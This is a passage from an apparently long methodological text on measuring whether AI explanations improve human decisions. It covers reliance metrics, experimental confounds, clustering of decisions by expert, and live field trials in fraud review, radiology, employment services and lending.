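Suppose that fraud analysts accept 70 percent of right advice and 40 percent of wrong advice when they see only the score. A panel of explanations raises these figures to 85 and 60 percent. Each payment needs a yes-or-no answer, so an analyst who rejects wrong advice gives the right one. If the advice is right in a share *p* of cases, then

Accuracy = p × (share of right advice accepted) + (1 − p) × (share of wrong advice rejected).

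| Advice is right in | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of cases | 69.0% | 80.5% | +11.5 points |
| About 57% of cases | 65.7% | 65.7% | 0 |
| 50% of cases | 65.0% | 62.5% | −2.5 points |

The panel changes accuracy by 15*p* − 20(1 − *p*) points, where *p* is the share of cases in which the model is right. The change is zero when *p* is 20/35, or about 57 percent. If the model is right nine times in ten, accuracy rises, but only because the analysts defer to the model more often. They have become slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong, since the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong advice has shrunk from 30 points to 25. A researcher using this model would still report that explanations improve judgement.

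Accepting wrong advice lowers accuracy less when a question has more than two possible answers than when it has only two, because someone who rejects the advice may still answer wrongly. For example, a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

Researchers often deliberately raise the share of wrong advice, because a good model makes too few mistakes to study. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 online participants whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Their model was right about 86 percent of reviews, but they picked the reviews so that it was right about exactly half of those each person saw. Their overall accuracy figures therefore apply to a much less accurate adviser than the model they built.

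Studies can correct for this by reporting acceptance separately for right and wrong advice, then recalculating accuracy for the mix at the workplace in question. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised acceptance of right advice by 4.7 points, and people overrode wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without. Taken at face value, these rates imply a gain in accuracy of 4.0 points if the advice is right 90 percent of the time and 1.2 points if it is right half the time. This assumes that people behave the same way with either mix, which may not be true if they notice frequent mistakes.

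A researcher can also test directly whether the explanation changed acceptance of right advice more than of wrong advice. That experiment found no sign that it did. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* criticizes the literature for often treating how much people rely on an AI and how well they decide as the same thing.

The mix of right and wrong advice can also differ between the arms of a single experiment. If the explained arm happens to contain more right advice, people in that arm will seem to decide better even if the explanations have no effect. Researchers can prevent this by showing the same cases to different people in each arm, or by grouping cases by whether the advice is right and then splitting each group at random between the arms.

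### Agreeing with wrong advice

Agreement with wrong advice is an imperfect measure of overreliance. An analyst who approves a fraudulent payment that the model also scored as safe may have followed the model, or she may have made the same mistake alone, because some fraud is hard for both to detect. (Some of the model's apparent mistakes are also errors in the labels.) If the explained arm contains more payments of this kind, a researcher who counts all agreement with wrong advice as overreliance will blame the explanations for overreliance that never happened. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of the usual measure.

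Schemmer and colleagues took a remedy from psychological research on human advisers. The participant answers unaided, then sees the advice, with or without an explanation, and answers again. Suppose an analyst reviews 100 payments this way, and the model is right about 80 of them.

| Advice | Her first answer | Payments | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 | 0 |
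| Right | Wrong | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Her final answer agrees with wrong advice on 11 of 20 payments, which looks like overreliance 55 percent of the time. But she had already got eight of those 11 wrong before seeing the advice, so it changed her answer on only three.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the 64 payments on which she and the model agreed from the start, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

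- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong first answers that she corrects after right advice. Here it is 9/24, or 37.5 percent.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of right first answers that she keeps after wrong advice. Here it is 9/12, or 75 percent.

Someone who always knew when to switch would score 100 percent on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, while someone who always followed the model would score 100 percent on the first and zero on the second.

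In the experiment with hotel reviews, half of the participants saw only the advice, and the others also saw the words that LIME had identified as most influential. The highlights raised relative AI reliance from 29.6 to 38.9 percent, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 71.9 percent without highlights and 69.5 percent with them, a difference well within the margin of error. The highlights therefore seem to have reduced underreliance without a detectable effect on overreliance. But each ratio was based on only about four reviews per person, and people do little better than chance at this task.

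Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten defined reliance by the final answer and ten used the ratios. Overreliance figures from the two groups are not comparable, because our analyst would score 55 percent by the final answer and 25 percent (3/12) by whether the advice changed a right answer.

The counts can also show whether a person switches too rarely or on the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the level of reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer, which is 12 out of 36 for this analyst. A perfect judge would switch on the 24 payments where the model was right and the analyst wrong, and would end with 92 right answers. A perfect judge limited to 12 switches would make them all on those payments and end with 80. The analyst ended with 74, which is 18 fewer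 than 92. She lost 12 of those 18 by switching too rarely and 6 by switching on the wrong payments.

This calculation generously assumes that each case contains enough information to show whether the model is right. Guo, Wu and colleagues also give a more cautious version that groups similar cases.

They applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. Explanations had not improved the results, and Bansal's team suspected overreliance. They found in their reanalysis that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so an explanation that simply made people more sceptical would have helped very little.

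### Committing to an answer first

Asking people for an answer before they see the advice can change how they respond to it. Someone who has already worked through a case needs the advice less, and may want to defend her first answer. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge both effects, and suspect that the second made their participants slow to accept correct advice.

Some researchers use the same procedure as a treatment. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) lists answering before seeing the advice as a "cognitive forcing" design, meant to make people think harder. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three cognitive forcing designs with 199 participants and found less overreliance than with simple explanations. If participants in every arm of an experiment have to answer first, that step may remove much of the overreliance that an explanation could have caused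 or reduced.

Professionals can be very reluctant to revise an answer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 kinds of finding in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own findings. Those eight then changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. The changes amounted to about 5 percent of the answers on which they had disagreed with the AI.

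The radiologists who answered first reported a finding 65 percent of the time when the AI marked it as present, compared with 71 percent for the others. On the findings with the most reliable labels, those who answered first were slightly less accurate when the AI was right (94 against 96 percent) and slightly more accurate when it was wrong (66 against 62 percent).

The experiment did not test explanations, but it suggests a problem for experiments that do. If an explanation is shown only after a radiologist has committed to an answer, it can change few decisions. A researcher could then find that the explanation has no effect, even if it would matter in ordinary use.

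The size of this problem varies. Guo, Wu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, also led by Fogliato, in which online participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. It found no clear difference in accuracy between participants who answered before seeing the advice and those who saw it immediately.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave numerical estimates before and after seeing an AI's estimate. On average, they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate (0.51, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it). An expert who first said 20 and then saw 40 would typically end near 30. Moving halfway is the best response if the expert and the AI are equally accurate and make unrelated errors. The advice appeared to influence experts more under time pressure, so an experiment without time pressure may understate its effect.

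One solution is to randomise both whether people give a first answer and whether they see an explanation, which takes four arms. If the explanation has the same effect with or without a first answer, the reliance ratios are probably safe to use. If its effect disappears when people answer first, the arms without a first answer are the better guide to a workplace where nobody has to give one.

A simpler solution is to have other analysts judge the same cases without advice. If they misjudge 8 of the 20 payments where the advice is wrong, and analysts with advice misjudge 11, the advice has added about three mistakes. This comparison gives the net effect on the group but doesn't show which individual decisions the advice changed. Schemmer and colleagues suggest predicting each person's first answer with a model trained on unaided decisions. People then don't have to commit to an answer before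 seeing the advice, but the model's errors affect the results.

Participants also have to give their first answer without seeing the AI's prediction. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues note that participants in one earlier study could scroll down to the prediction while still working on that answer.

### What else changes on the screen

An advice-only arm isolates the effect of the explanation only if the advice is the same in both arms. A language model that has to give its reasons may also give a different diagnosis, as GPT-4 did for the radiologists, and researchers would then attribute the effect of better advice to the explanation. They can avoid this by storing one piece of advice for each case and attaching every version of the explanation to it afterwards.

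An explanation can also reveal how sure the model is. Six red bars make the model look more certain than three red and three green. If people in the advice-only arm cannot see the model's confidence, they may do worse only because they lack that number, which is much easier to provide than a panel of explanations. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues therefore treat advice with a confidence figure as the stronger comparison, and point out that not every earlier study used it.

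In a reanalysis by Guo, Wu and colleagues of an experiment on fake hotel reviews, people who saw the model's overall accuracy were better at choosing when to follow it than people who saw heat maps over the text. This is probably because an accuracy figure shows how often the model is right, while a heat map shows what the model responded to.

Even when both groups see the same advice and confidence, the presence of an explanation panel may affect decisions more than its content does, so the later fraud experiment included placebo explanations. Comparing the panel with advice alone is enough for a merchant deciding whether to install it, but a researcher who wants to attribute an effect to SHAP also needs to compare it with a placebo. The placebo has to appear in the same format and at the same stage of the experiment as the real explanation, or the comparison introduces new confounds.

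Small differences in format can have large effects. In the experiment with veterinary radiologists, a red triangle appeared beside a finding when the AI's confidence reached 60 percent. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20 percent of the findings with AI confidence of 55 to 59 percent and 48 percent of those with 60 to 65 percent. They could read the confidence figure in both cases. Fogliato and colleagues estimated that the triangle itself raised the reporting rate by about 24 percentage points.

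A bright heat map could work much like the triangle. If a researcher compares it with a plain list of features, any difference may be due to the colours. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues avoided this by giving all eight versions of their explanation the same layout. The versions can be compared fairly with one another, but the arm without explanations necessarily had an emptier screen. Only a placebo could have shown what effect the panel's presence alone had.

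Longer explanations take longer to read, and extra time can improve a decision by itself. Fogliato and colleagues describe a cognitive forcing design that makes people wait while a slow AI appears to load. Designs of this kind have reduced reliance on AI and improved performance, but they slow decisions down. A long explanation might therefore help only because it delays people from clicking "accept". Under a strict deadline, the comparison can instead be biased against explanations, because reading them leaves less time to check evidence such as a payment record.

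Researchers can match explanations for length and give every arm the same time limits. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues made participants wait at least 90 seconds before moving to the next step, which makes an explanation less likely to help merely by slowing people down. Employers rarely impose such a wait, so an experiment that uses one should also measure how long people take when they are free to move on.

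Adjusting for reading time in the analysis is a poor substitute. If an explanation works by prompting a doctor to look at the scan again, the second look takes time, so the adjustment removes part of the benefit the researcher wanted to measure. The same problem affects the adjustment for decision time in the GPT-4 experiment.

### Order and learning

People usually get faster during an experiment, regardless of what they are shown. In the audit by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, a one-unit rise in practice (the logarithm of the number of cases already reviewed) went with a 21 percent fall in typical decision time but no detectable change in accuracy. None of the eight explanations changed decision time by more than 16 percent. If the explanations had always come last, they could easily have appeared to save time.

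In a *crossover* design, every analyst works both with and without explanations, but half start with them and half start without. Suppose practice adds 4 points of accuracy in the second half of the experiment and the explanations do nothing. Analysts who get explanations second do 4 points better with them, and analysts who get them first do 4 points worse with them. The average difference is zero, which is correct. If every analyst had received explanations second, the researcher would have wrongly attributed a 4-point gain to the explanations.

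Each set of payments should also appear with explanations for half of the analysts and without them for the other half, so that an easy set does not favour either condition. With three conditions and three analysts, each analyst can start with a different condition and move through them in the same cycle, so that every condition appears once in every position.

Crossover designs have a weakness called carry-over. An analyst may learn from the explanation panel that an unfamiliar device is a warning sign, and keep using this knowledge after the panel is removed. Her later decisions without explanations then improve, which makes the explanations look less useful than they were. A break between the halves helps people forget particular cases, but not general lessons like this one. When explanations might teach something lasting, it is safer to assign different people to each arm, or to rely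 on the first half of the crossover, before anyone changes condition.

Mixing the conditions from case to case removes most of the effect of practice, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues randomised the versions each participant saw. But switching so often gives people little time to learn to use any one kind of explanation, so the training period that Amarasinghe and colleagues propose for each method matters more.

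### Many decisions from few people

Professionals can work at very different speeds. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, the fastest veterinary radiologist spent just over a minute on each image, and the slowest more than six. When an arm contains eight people, one unusually careful reader can create a difference between arms that has nothing to do with the explanations. The researchers reduced this risk by balancing their groups for years of experience and for previous work labelling images for AI.

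A large number of decisions doesn't solve the problem, because decisions by the same person resemble one another. Statisticians call this clustering and measure it with the intra-analyst correlation, the share of all the variation in results that comes from lasting differences between analysts. With *m* analysts, *n* cases each and a correlation of ρ, the number of independent cases that would carry the same information is

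Effective number = mn / [ 1 + (n − 1)ρ ].

Suppose a researcher assigns each analyst to a single arm, with three analysts per arm and 167 cases per analyst. If ρ is 0.05, the 501 decisions in an arm carry as much information as 501/9.3, or about 54, independent ones. At an accuracy of 80 percent, the standard error for each arm is about 5.4 points. A researcher who treated the decisions as independent would calculate 1.8 points, and would often mistake differences between the analysts in the two arms for an effect of explanations.

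With three analysts, doubling the cases to 334 each raises the effective sample size only from 54 to 57, and adding more can never raise it above 60. Thirty analysts with 17 cases each would give an effective sample size of about 283.

When every analyst works in every arm, the researcher can compare each analyst with herself. A lenient analyst is lenient with and without explanations, so her leniency cancels out. But explanations may help some analysts more than others. Suppose they raise one analyst's accuracy by 8 points and another's by 2, and lower a third's by 4. The average gain is 2 points, but as an estimate for fraud analysts in general, it has a standard error of about 3.5 points, even if the researcher measured each analyst's effect perfectly. With twelve analysts and the same spread, the standard error would be 1.7.

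Experiments have found such differences between people. About a quarter of the dermatologists in the melanoma experiment did worse with explanations. In the 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cognitive forcing helped people more if they enjoyed effortful thinking.

A *mixed-effects model* is a regression that takes these differences into account. For analyst *i* and case *j*, a simple version is

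log-odds of a right decision = β<sub>0</sub> + a<sub>i</sub> + c<sub>j</sub> + (β<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>i</sub>) × explanation,

where "explanation" is 1 if the analyst saw one and 0 if she didn't. The term *a<sub>i</sub>* allows some analysts to be better than others, and *c<sub>j</sub>* allows some cases to be easier. The average effect of the explanation is β<sub>1</sub>, and *b<sub>i</sub>* is how far the effect on this analyst departs from that average. The model treats the analysts and cases as samples from larger groups, and widens the margin of error to reflect how much they vary.

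A model without the term *b<sub>i</sub>* assumes that explanations affect everyone equally. The main regressions by Amarasinghe and colleagues adjusted for each analyst's usual speed but estimated a single slowdown for all three analysts. Adding *b<sub>i</sub>* would not have helped much, because three people are too few to show how widely the effect varies among fraud analysts. With so few people, it is more informative to publish each person's results separately and limit the conclusion to that team.

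Studies need to sample cases as carefully as they sample people. The radiologists who tested GPT-4's explanations all read the same 20 cases, so recruiting another hundred radiologists would have shown little about how well the explanations work for other patients.

Fogliato and colleagues had 25,080 decisions from 19 radiologists. They calculated margins of error by repeatedly resampling whole radiologists instead of single decisions, which accounts for the similarity among decisions by the same radiologist. Before the analysis, they estimated that they had a 60 percent chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement with the AI. Treating the decisions as independent would have made the study look far more powerful.

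### Ratings as results

Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 also collected subjective measures such as confidence, trust and perceived usefulness. Subjective measures are useful alongside measures of decisions because professionals may refuse to use a tool they dislike.

People can make better decisions with a design they rate lower. In *To Trust or to Think*, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The veterinary radiologists who answered first were also less impressed by the AI's advice but resisted its mistakes slightly better.

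Trust is not a reliable guide to decision quality either. Participants in the hotel-review experiment who trusted the AI more were better at accepting correct advice but worse at rejecting wrong advice. Higher trust could therefore go with better or worse decisions, depending again on how often the model is right.

Confidence ratings are more useful when researchers compare them with accuracy on each case. An explanation that makes analysts surer of their right decisions and less sure of their wrong ones will help them judge when to ask a colleague. An explanation that merely gives an impression of competence would raise their confidence equally in both, which wouldn't help them spot their mistakes. Researchers can also record what people do when they have doubts. Fogliato and colleagues had each radiologist say whether a finding needed a second opinion, and the fraud analysts could escalate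 a payment.

### Many chances to find something

The more outcomes a study tests, the more likely it is to find a significant effect by chance. If explanations have no effect and a researcher runs ten independent tests at the 10 percent level, the probability of at least one significant result is 65 percent. A paper that reports only that result will seem to show a benefit.

The usual correction for multiple tests is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests, though researchers can disagree about which tests to count. Amarasinghe and colleagues had two main measures of performance, revenue lost and decision time, and compared three explanation methods with the score alone. Those six tests lower the threshold from 0.10 to about 0.017. The slowdown with SHAP is still significant (p = 0.01), but the slowdown with TreeInterpreter is not (p = 0.03). If all nine measures in their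 summary of results count, there are 27 tests, the threshold falls below 0.004, and neither slowdown is significant. That threshold is too strict because many of the nine measures overlap. But since the conclusion depends on which tests are counted, researchers should name the main outcome before seeing the data.

Some results remain significant even after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested eight explanations on six outcomes, or 48 combinations. The rise in confidence with the conditional variant was about 3.6 standard errors, which would still be significant if the 5 percent threshold were divided by 48.

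Unplanned analyses can still be useful if researchers label them clearly. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, the AI influenced veterinary radiologists mainly on findings that were not dangerous to the animal. The researchers said they had not planned this comparison, so the result is a good hypothesis for another experiment to test.

The table shows how each confound tends to distort the apparent benefit of explanations, and how to prevent it.

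| Confound | Direction of the error | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Advice differs between arms | Upwards if the explained advice is better | Store one piece of advice per case; show confidence in every arm |
| Presence of a panel | Usually upwards | Placebo explanations in the same format |
| Layout, length and reading time | Either way | Match format, length and time limits; report time as a result |
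| Case mix | Upwards if the advice is usually right, downwards if it is often wrong | Separate results for right and wrong advice; recalculate for the workplace |
| Mistakes people would make alone | Overstates overreliance | A no-advice arm or a first answer |
| Commitment to a first answer | Often towards zero | Randomise whether people answer first |
| Order and learning | Upwards if explanations come last | Crossover design or random mixing |
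| Carry-over | Towards zero | Separate groups, or the first half of a crossover |
| Differences between experts | Either way, with false precision | More experts, each working in every arm; mixed-effects model |
| Ratings used as results | Usually upwards | Measure decisions; compare confidence with accuracy |
| Many outcomes | Upwards if only successes appear | One main outcome named in advance; stricter thresholds |

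## What changes when the decisions are live

In an experiment with archived payments, the researcher knows which ones were fraudulent. In a live queue, the merchant usually learns that an approved payment was fraudulent when the cardholder disputes the charge, but nobody finds out whether a rejected payment was. Lenders have the same problem, because they can't see whether an applicant they refused would have defaulted. Live studies also run for weeks or months, during which analysts talk to one another, lose interest in the tool and receive new versions of the model.

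### Missing outcomes

Suppose the merchant randomly splits 2,000 live payments between two arms, one with the explanation panel and one without, and each arm contains 150 frauds. The panel makes analysts more suspicious, so they reject twice as many payments with it as without it.

| | Score only | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payments rejected | 200 | 400 |
| Frauds among them (never observed) | 100 | 120 |
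| Payments approved | 800 | 600 |
| Frauds among them (observed later) | 50 | 30 |
| Accuracy on approved payments | 93.8% | 95.0% |
| True accuracy on all payments | 85.0% | 69.0% |

The explanation panel lowers accuracy by 16 points, because analysts turn away 280 honest customers instead of 100. But the merchant can check only the approved payments, and on those the panel appears to raise accuracy by about one point. Randomising the payments does not prevent this error, since the panel changes which outcomes the merchant can observe. Accuracy is 95 percent with the score and 97 percent with the explanation if the merchant counts every rejection as correct, but 75 and 57 percent if it counts every rejection as wrong. The merchant cannot tell which arm did better without some information about the rejected payments.

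The merchant could get that information by letting through a random tenth of the payments its analysts reject. It would release 20 payments from one arm and 40 from the other, and expect to find 10 and 12 frauds. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of the missing fraud counts, 100 and 120. The merchant would let through about 22 extra frauds, and the estimate would still be rough, because a fraud rate of 30 percent among 40 payments has a standard error of about 7 points. It could lose less money by releasing only small orders, but the estimate would then not cover larger ones.

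Nobody could do this with patients who may be seriously ill. A hospital can instead ask independent experts to review a random sample of all decisions, without telling them which arm of the trial a case came from or showing them the explanation. In *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, an evaluation in Kenyan neonatal units, independent experts judged 75 percent of a system's recommendations correct and another 15 percent partly correct. To test an explanation, experts would also have to judge the health workers' final decisions. Experts also make mistakes, as the wrong labels in the contract study showed.

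The problem is severe at child-welfare hotlines, because when a screener decides that a call needs no investigation, the agency may never learn whether the child was in danger. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied reliance at one hotline where a technical fault had given screeners wrong risk scores for some calls. The researchers worked out what the scores should have been, so they did not need to know what had happened to each child. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They saw scores without explanations, so the study tested only the tool. But it suggests that professionals can catch some errors using what they already know, and an explanation is useful only if it helps them catch more.

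Sometimes the outcome is visible, but the decision has changed it. If a job counsellor correctly identifies someone as likely to stay unemployed and arranges training that works, that person finds a job and the assessment looks wrong. Researchers can avoid judging whether each assessment was right by comparing outcomes, such as how many people found work, between randomised groups.

### Colleagues who talk to each other

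Suppose the explanation panel raises analysts' accuracy by 6 points, mostly because they learn from it which merchant codes to distrust. These analysts mention the codes to colleagues in the advice-only arm, whose accuracy rises by 2 points. The trial will then show a benefit of 4 points.

The size of this problem depends on what the researcher randomises. Assigning each analyst to one arm avoids carry-over but does not stop colleagues in different arms from talking. This design works better when the participants have different employers, as in the field experiment that Costello, Down and Mehta ran with lenders who used the same credit platform. Their experiment tested how much discretion lenders should have, not explanations.

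Randomising whole teams keeps the two arms more separate, but an employer rarely has many teams. With six teams, there are only 20 ways to choose the three that receive explanations. Even if the actual split favours the teams with explanations more than any other split would, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20, or one in ten if the researcher counts differences in either direction, no matter how many payments each team handles.

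Another option is a staggered, or *stepped-wedge*, design. All six teams start with advice only, and each month one more team, chosen at random, gets the explanations. There are 720 possible orders instead of 20 possible splits, and the researcher can compare each team with its own earlier performance. Employers may also find this design easier to accept, because every team eventually gets the panel. However, more teams have explanations in the later months, so a quieter season or a better model during those months could look like a benefit of the panel. The researcher also has to compare teams within the same month.

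### Explanations at six job centres

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a live randomised comparison of advice with and without explanations at a public employment service in the European Union. Counsellors there must assess each newly registered person's risk of staying unemployed for a year or more. From October 2019 to June 2020, a model gave them a risk score and a rating of low, medium or high. They could keep or replace the rating, and then stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5.

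The researchers randomised six job centres. At three, 77 counsellors saw only the advice. At the other three, 79 counsellors also saw the six features with the largest SHAP values in the direction of the rating, or three in each direction if the rating was medium. The researchers collected outcomes in December 2021, which gave even the last people to register 18 months to find work.

Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2021) report in *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* that, overall, explanations raised confidence slightly and had a negligible effect on the quality of decisions.

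The later analysis by Wan and colleagues found harm in one group of cases. The model tended to associate a college education with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, whereas counsellors in the advice-only arm tended to lower graduates' ratings. The researchers therefore divided the 5,728 cases that the model had rated high-risk into those where college education was among the six features and those where it was not. For the advice-only arm, they used the features the panel would have shown.

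| High-risk ratings | Effect of explanations on accuracy |
|---|---|
| College education not among the six features | −3.5 points |
| College education among the six features | −13.9 points |

Wan and colleagues suggest that the explanation drew counsellors' attention to the feature they disagreed about and away from others that mattered. Most of the additional harm came from cases where counsellors overrode the model. This breakdown is less reliable than the main comparison because explanations may have changed which ratings counsellors overrode, so the overridden cases in the two arms may differ.

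The six centres registered nearly 45,000 people during the experiment, so even a large loss in these cases could leave the overall average almost unchanged. But the evidence for the loss is weaker than the paper's significance tests suggest. The reported standard errors are about as small as they would be if all 5,728 decisions were independent, although the researchers randomised only six centres. Comparing people with and without a college education removes any lasting difference in skill between the centres, but not differences in how easily graduates find work in each town. The researchers also identified the disputed feature from the experiment's own data. And if counsellors gave more help to people they rated high-risk, some ratings that were correct when made would have looked wrong later.

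Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) explain in *Explainability’s Gain is Optimality’s Loss?* that technical limits prevented the researchers from randomising individual counsellors. Counsellors in the two arms were similar in age, education, gender and years of service, but differed in how many people they saw each month. The 2022 analysis found that explanations raised confidence more when they matched what the counsellors already seemed to believe. The effect on confidence was 0.28 points higher with at least four matching features than with none. It grew with the number of matching features, which the researchers consider strong evidence that it did not come from differences between centres. Their test drew cases at random instead of reassigning whole centres, so it too probably understates the uncertainty.

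*1 + 1 > 2?* (2025) reports a more favourable result from a second field experiment, run with a large Asian microloan company. The experiment varied how much information loan evaluators had and whether they saw explanations. Evaluators with only extensive information or only explanations did not improve on the machine's decisions. When they had both, their involvement significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine alone. The researchers argue that the combination prompted evaluators to think again and to connect new information with features they had overlooked.

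This suggests that explanations may help people who have enough other information to question the advice. But a significant result in one arm and none in another does not prove that the two arms differ, and the reported gain is relative to the machine working alone. Also, because only granted loans can default, evaluators could lower the default rate by refusing more applicants, including some who would have repaid.

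*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment comparing an interpretable model with an uninterpretable one that performed about as well. Employees of a fashion company used the models to decide how many products to send to each store. When employees felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the uninterpretable model and made better decisions with it. In interviews, the researchers found that employees sometimes rejected the interpretable model's recommendations because they overestimated their understanding of how it worked. Because the experiment compared two different models, it does not isolate the effect of explanations.

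### Being watched

Professionals who know that researchers are watching may read an explanation they would normally skip. This can distort a trial even if the researchers watch both arms equally, because only one arm has explanations to read.

In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested a tool at Britain's National Crime Agency that searches for sexual offences by the same offender. For each offence, the tool listed the 20 past crimes most likely to be linked to it and gave a probability for each. Coloured cells showed how much five features, such as distance and similarity of behaviour, had contributed. Six police analysts completed 16 closely observed sessions between them. Two researchers took notes, software recorded mouse clicks, and an eye-tracker with a chin rest followed the analysts' gaze.

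The analysts looked at all five features, most often at distance and similarity of behaviour. They also regularly opened a separate table of the offenders' behaviour to check the model's suggestions. Their ratings of the tool rose in both the second and third sessions, although the tool had not changed. Woodhams and colleagues attribute this to growing familiarity. But everyone worked through the crimes in the same order, starting with the most complex, and two of the six analysts missed the third session. The later ratings may have been higher partly because the work was easier or because different people were answering.

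The missing analysts do affect another of the study's results. Analysts kept the behaviour table open for an average of 2.5 minutes each time they opened it in the first session, 1.7 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Woodhams and colleagues interpret the drop from 1.7 to 1.6 as further evidence of familiarity. But among the four analysts who attended every session, the average fell from 2.2 to 1.2 minutes and then rose to 1.6. When people drop out of a study, researchers should track the same individuals over time.

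The analysts worked on real crimes that the researchers had selected in advance, so the study was closer to an archived-case study than a live one. Every session included the explanations, so the study evaluated the tool as a whole and cannot show what the explanations contributed, including whether they made decisions more accurate.

System logs are less intrusive than observers. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (2026), Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues measured use of a language-model system at Kenyan clinics from the records of every consultation over eight months, and collected further data from 42 staff. Researchers can also let a trial run for a few weeks before counting decisions, so that the novelty wears off.

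### When people stop using the tool

A trial in a busy emergency department, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, found that doctors used an AI system less and less. Yesil (2026) reports in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* that the trial followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two parallel units. Doctors in one unit could use SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models, while the other unit worked as usual. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but the average stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

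Use of the system fell from 68 to 30 percent over the four-week study. Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open it by 28 percent (95 percent interval, 17 to 38). At that rate, a doctor who opens it for half of her patients at the start of a shift will open it for about 21 percent after four hours and 7 percent after eight. Yesil attributes the overall decline to tiredness. Tiredness could explain the fall within each shift, but it doesn't explain the decline over four weeks unless shifts had become longer or harder.

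The trial compared a unit that had the system with one that did not, so it tested the tool and not its explanations. But a similar decline in use could easily hide the effect of an explanation. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by 5 points whenever an analyst opens it. The average gain is 3.4 points if she opens it for 68 percent of payments, but 1.5 points if she opens it for 30 percent. Detecting the smaller gain takes about five times as many payments.

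Researchers should therefore log whether and for how long each person opens the explanation, but still compare all the cases in one arm with all the cases in the other. Comparing cases where people opened the explanation with cases where they didn't would be misleading, because people choose when to open it. The emergency doctors had about three times the odds of using SHAKED when consulting radiology. If analysts open explanations mainly for difficult payments, they will make more wrong decisions on those payments even if the explanations help.

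People may also avoid explanations on purpose. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, a 2026 study, participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans. They were more likely to override the AI when explanations revealed that it penalised women or non-White borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. According to the study's registry entry, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, the plan was to recruit participants from an online panel, so professional loan officers might behave differently. Still, a bank that ties staff pay to loan repayment has a reason to check whether staff open the explanations.

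### Model updates and slow outcomes

If the merchant retrains its fraud model during a trial, both the scores and the explanations change. If payments are randomised, the arms can still be compared fairly because both switch to the new model at the same time, but the result will be an average over two models. The merchant can avoid averaging over models by freezing the model during the trial. If that would let in too much new fraud, it can record the version used for each payment and analyse the versions separately.

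A tool's faults can also appear during a study. The crime-linkage analysts noticed that one of the tool's charts showed wrong data, and Woodhams and colleagues discarded all the results for that chart. In a live study, some decisions based on the chart would already have taken effect.

Delayed reports of outcomes create a different bias. If cardholders take up to three months to report fraud, payments approved last week will look safer than payments approved in the spring. In a staggered trial, more of the recent payments have explanations, so the explanations will seem to prevent fraud. Following every payment for the same length of time removes this bias, but delays the result. A merchant that needs an earlier answer can have experts review a sample of decisions.

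Some researchers prefer to track figures that an organisation already collects. Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring*, came to this view after several years of working with child-welfare call screeners on Sibyl, a system for explaining model outputs. They concluded that formal user studies took too much of the screeners' time, often outside working hours, and could not reproduce the complexity of real decisions. They retained lists of feature contributions partly because users had found these explanations the most useful, but a user study cannot show whether screeners made better decisions on live calls.

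Zytek and colleagues planned to introduce Sibyl for wind turbines, track performance for one to three months and compare it with similar periods in the past. The goal was to help engineers prevent brake-pad failures, but only about one occurs each month across all the turbines, too few to show a difference. They therefore favoured measuring the share of alerts that engineers investigate further. That figure is quick to collect, but it would also rise if explanations persuaded engineers to investigate false alarms. Comparing with past periods also can't separate Sibyl's effect from that of other changes, such as in the weather or the model. Showing explanations for a random half of the alerts would take little extra effort and would isolate their effect.

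### When researchers may withhold an explanation

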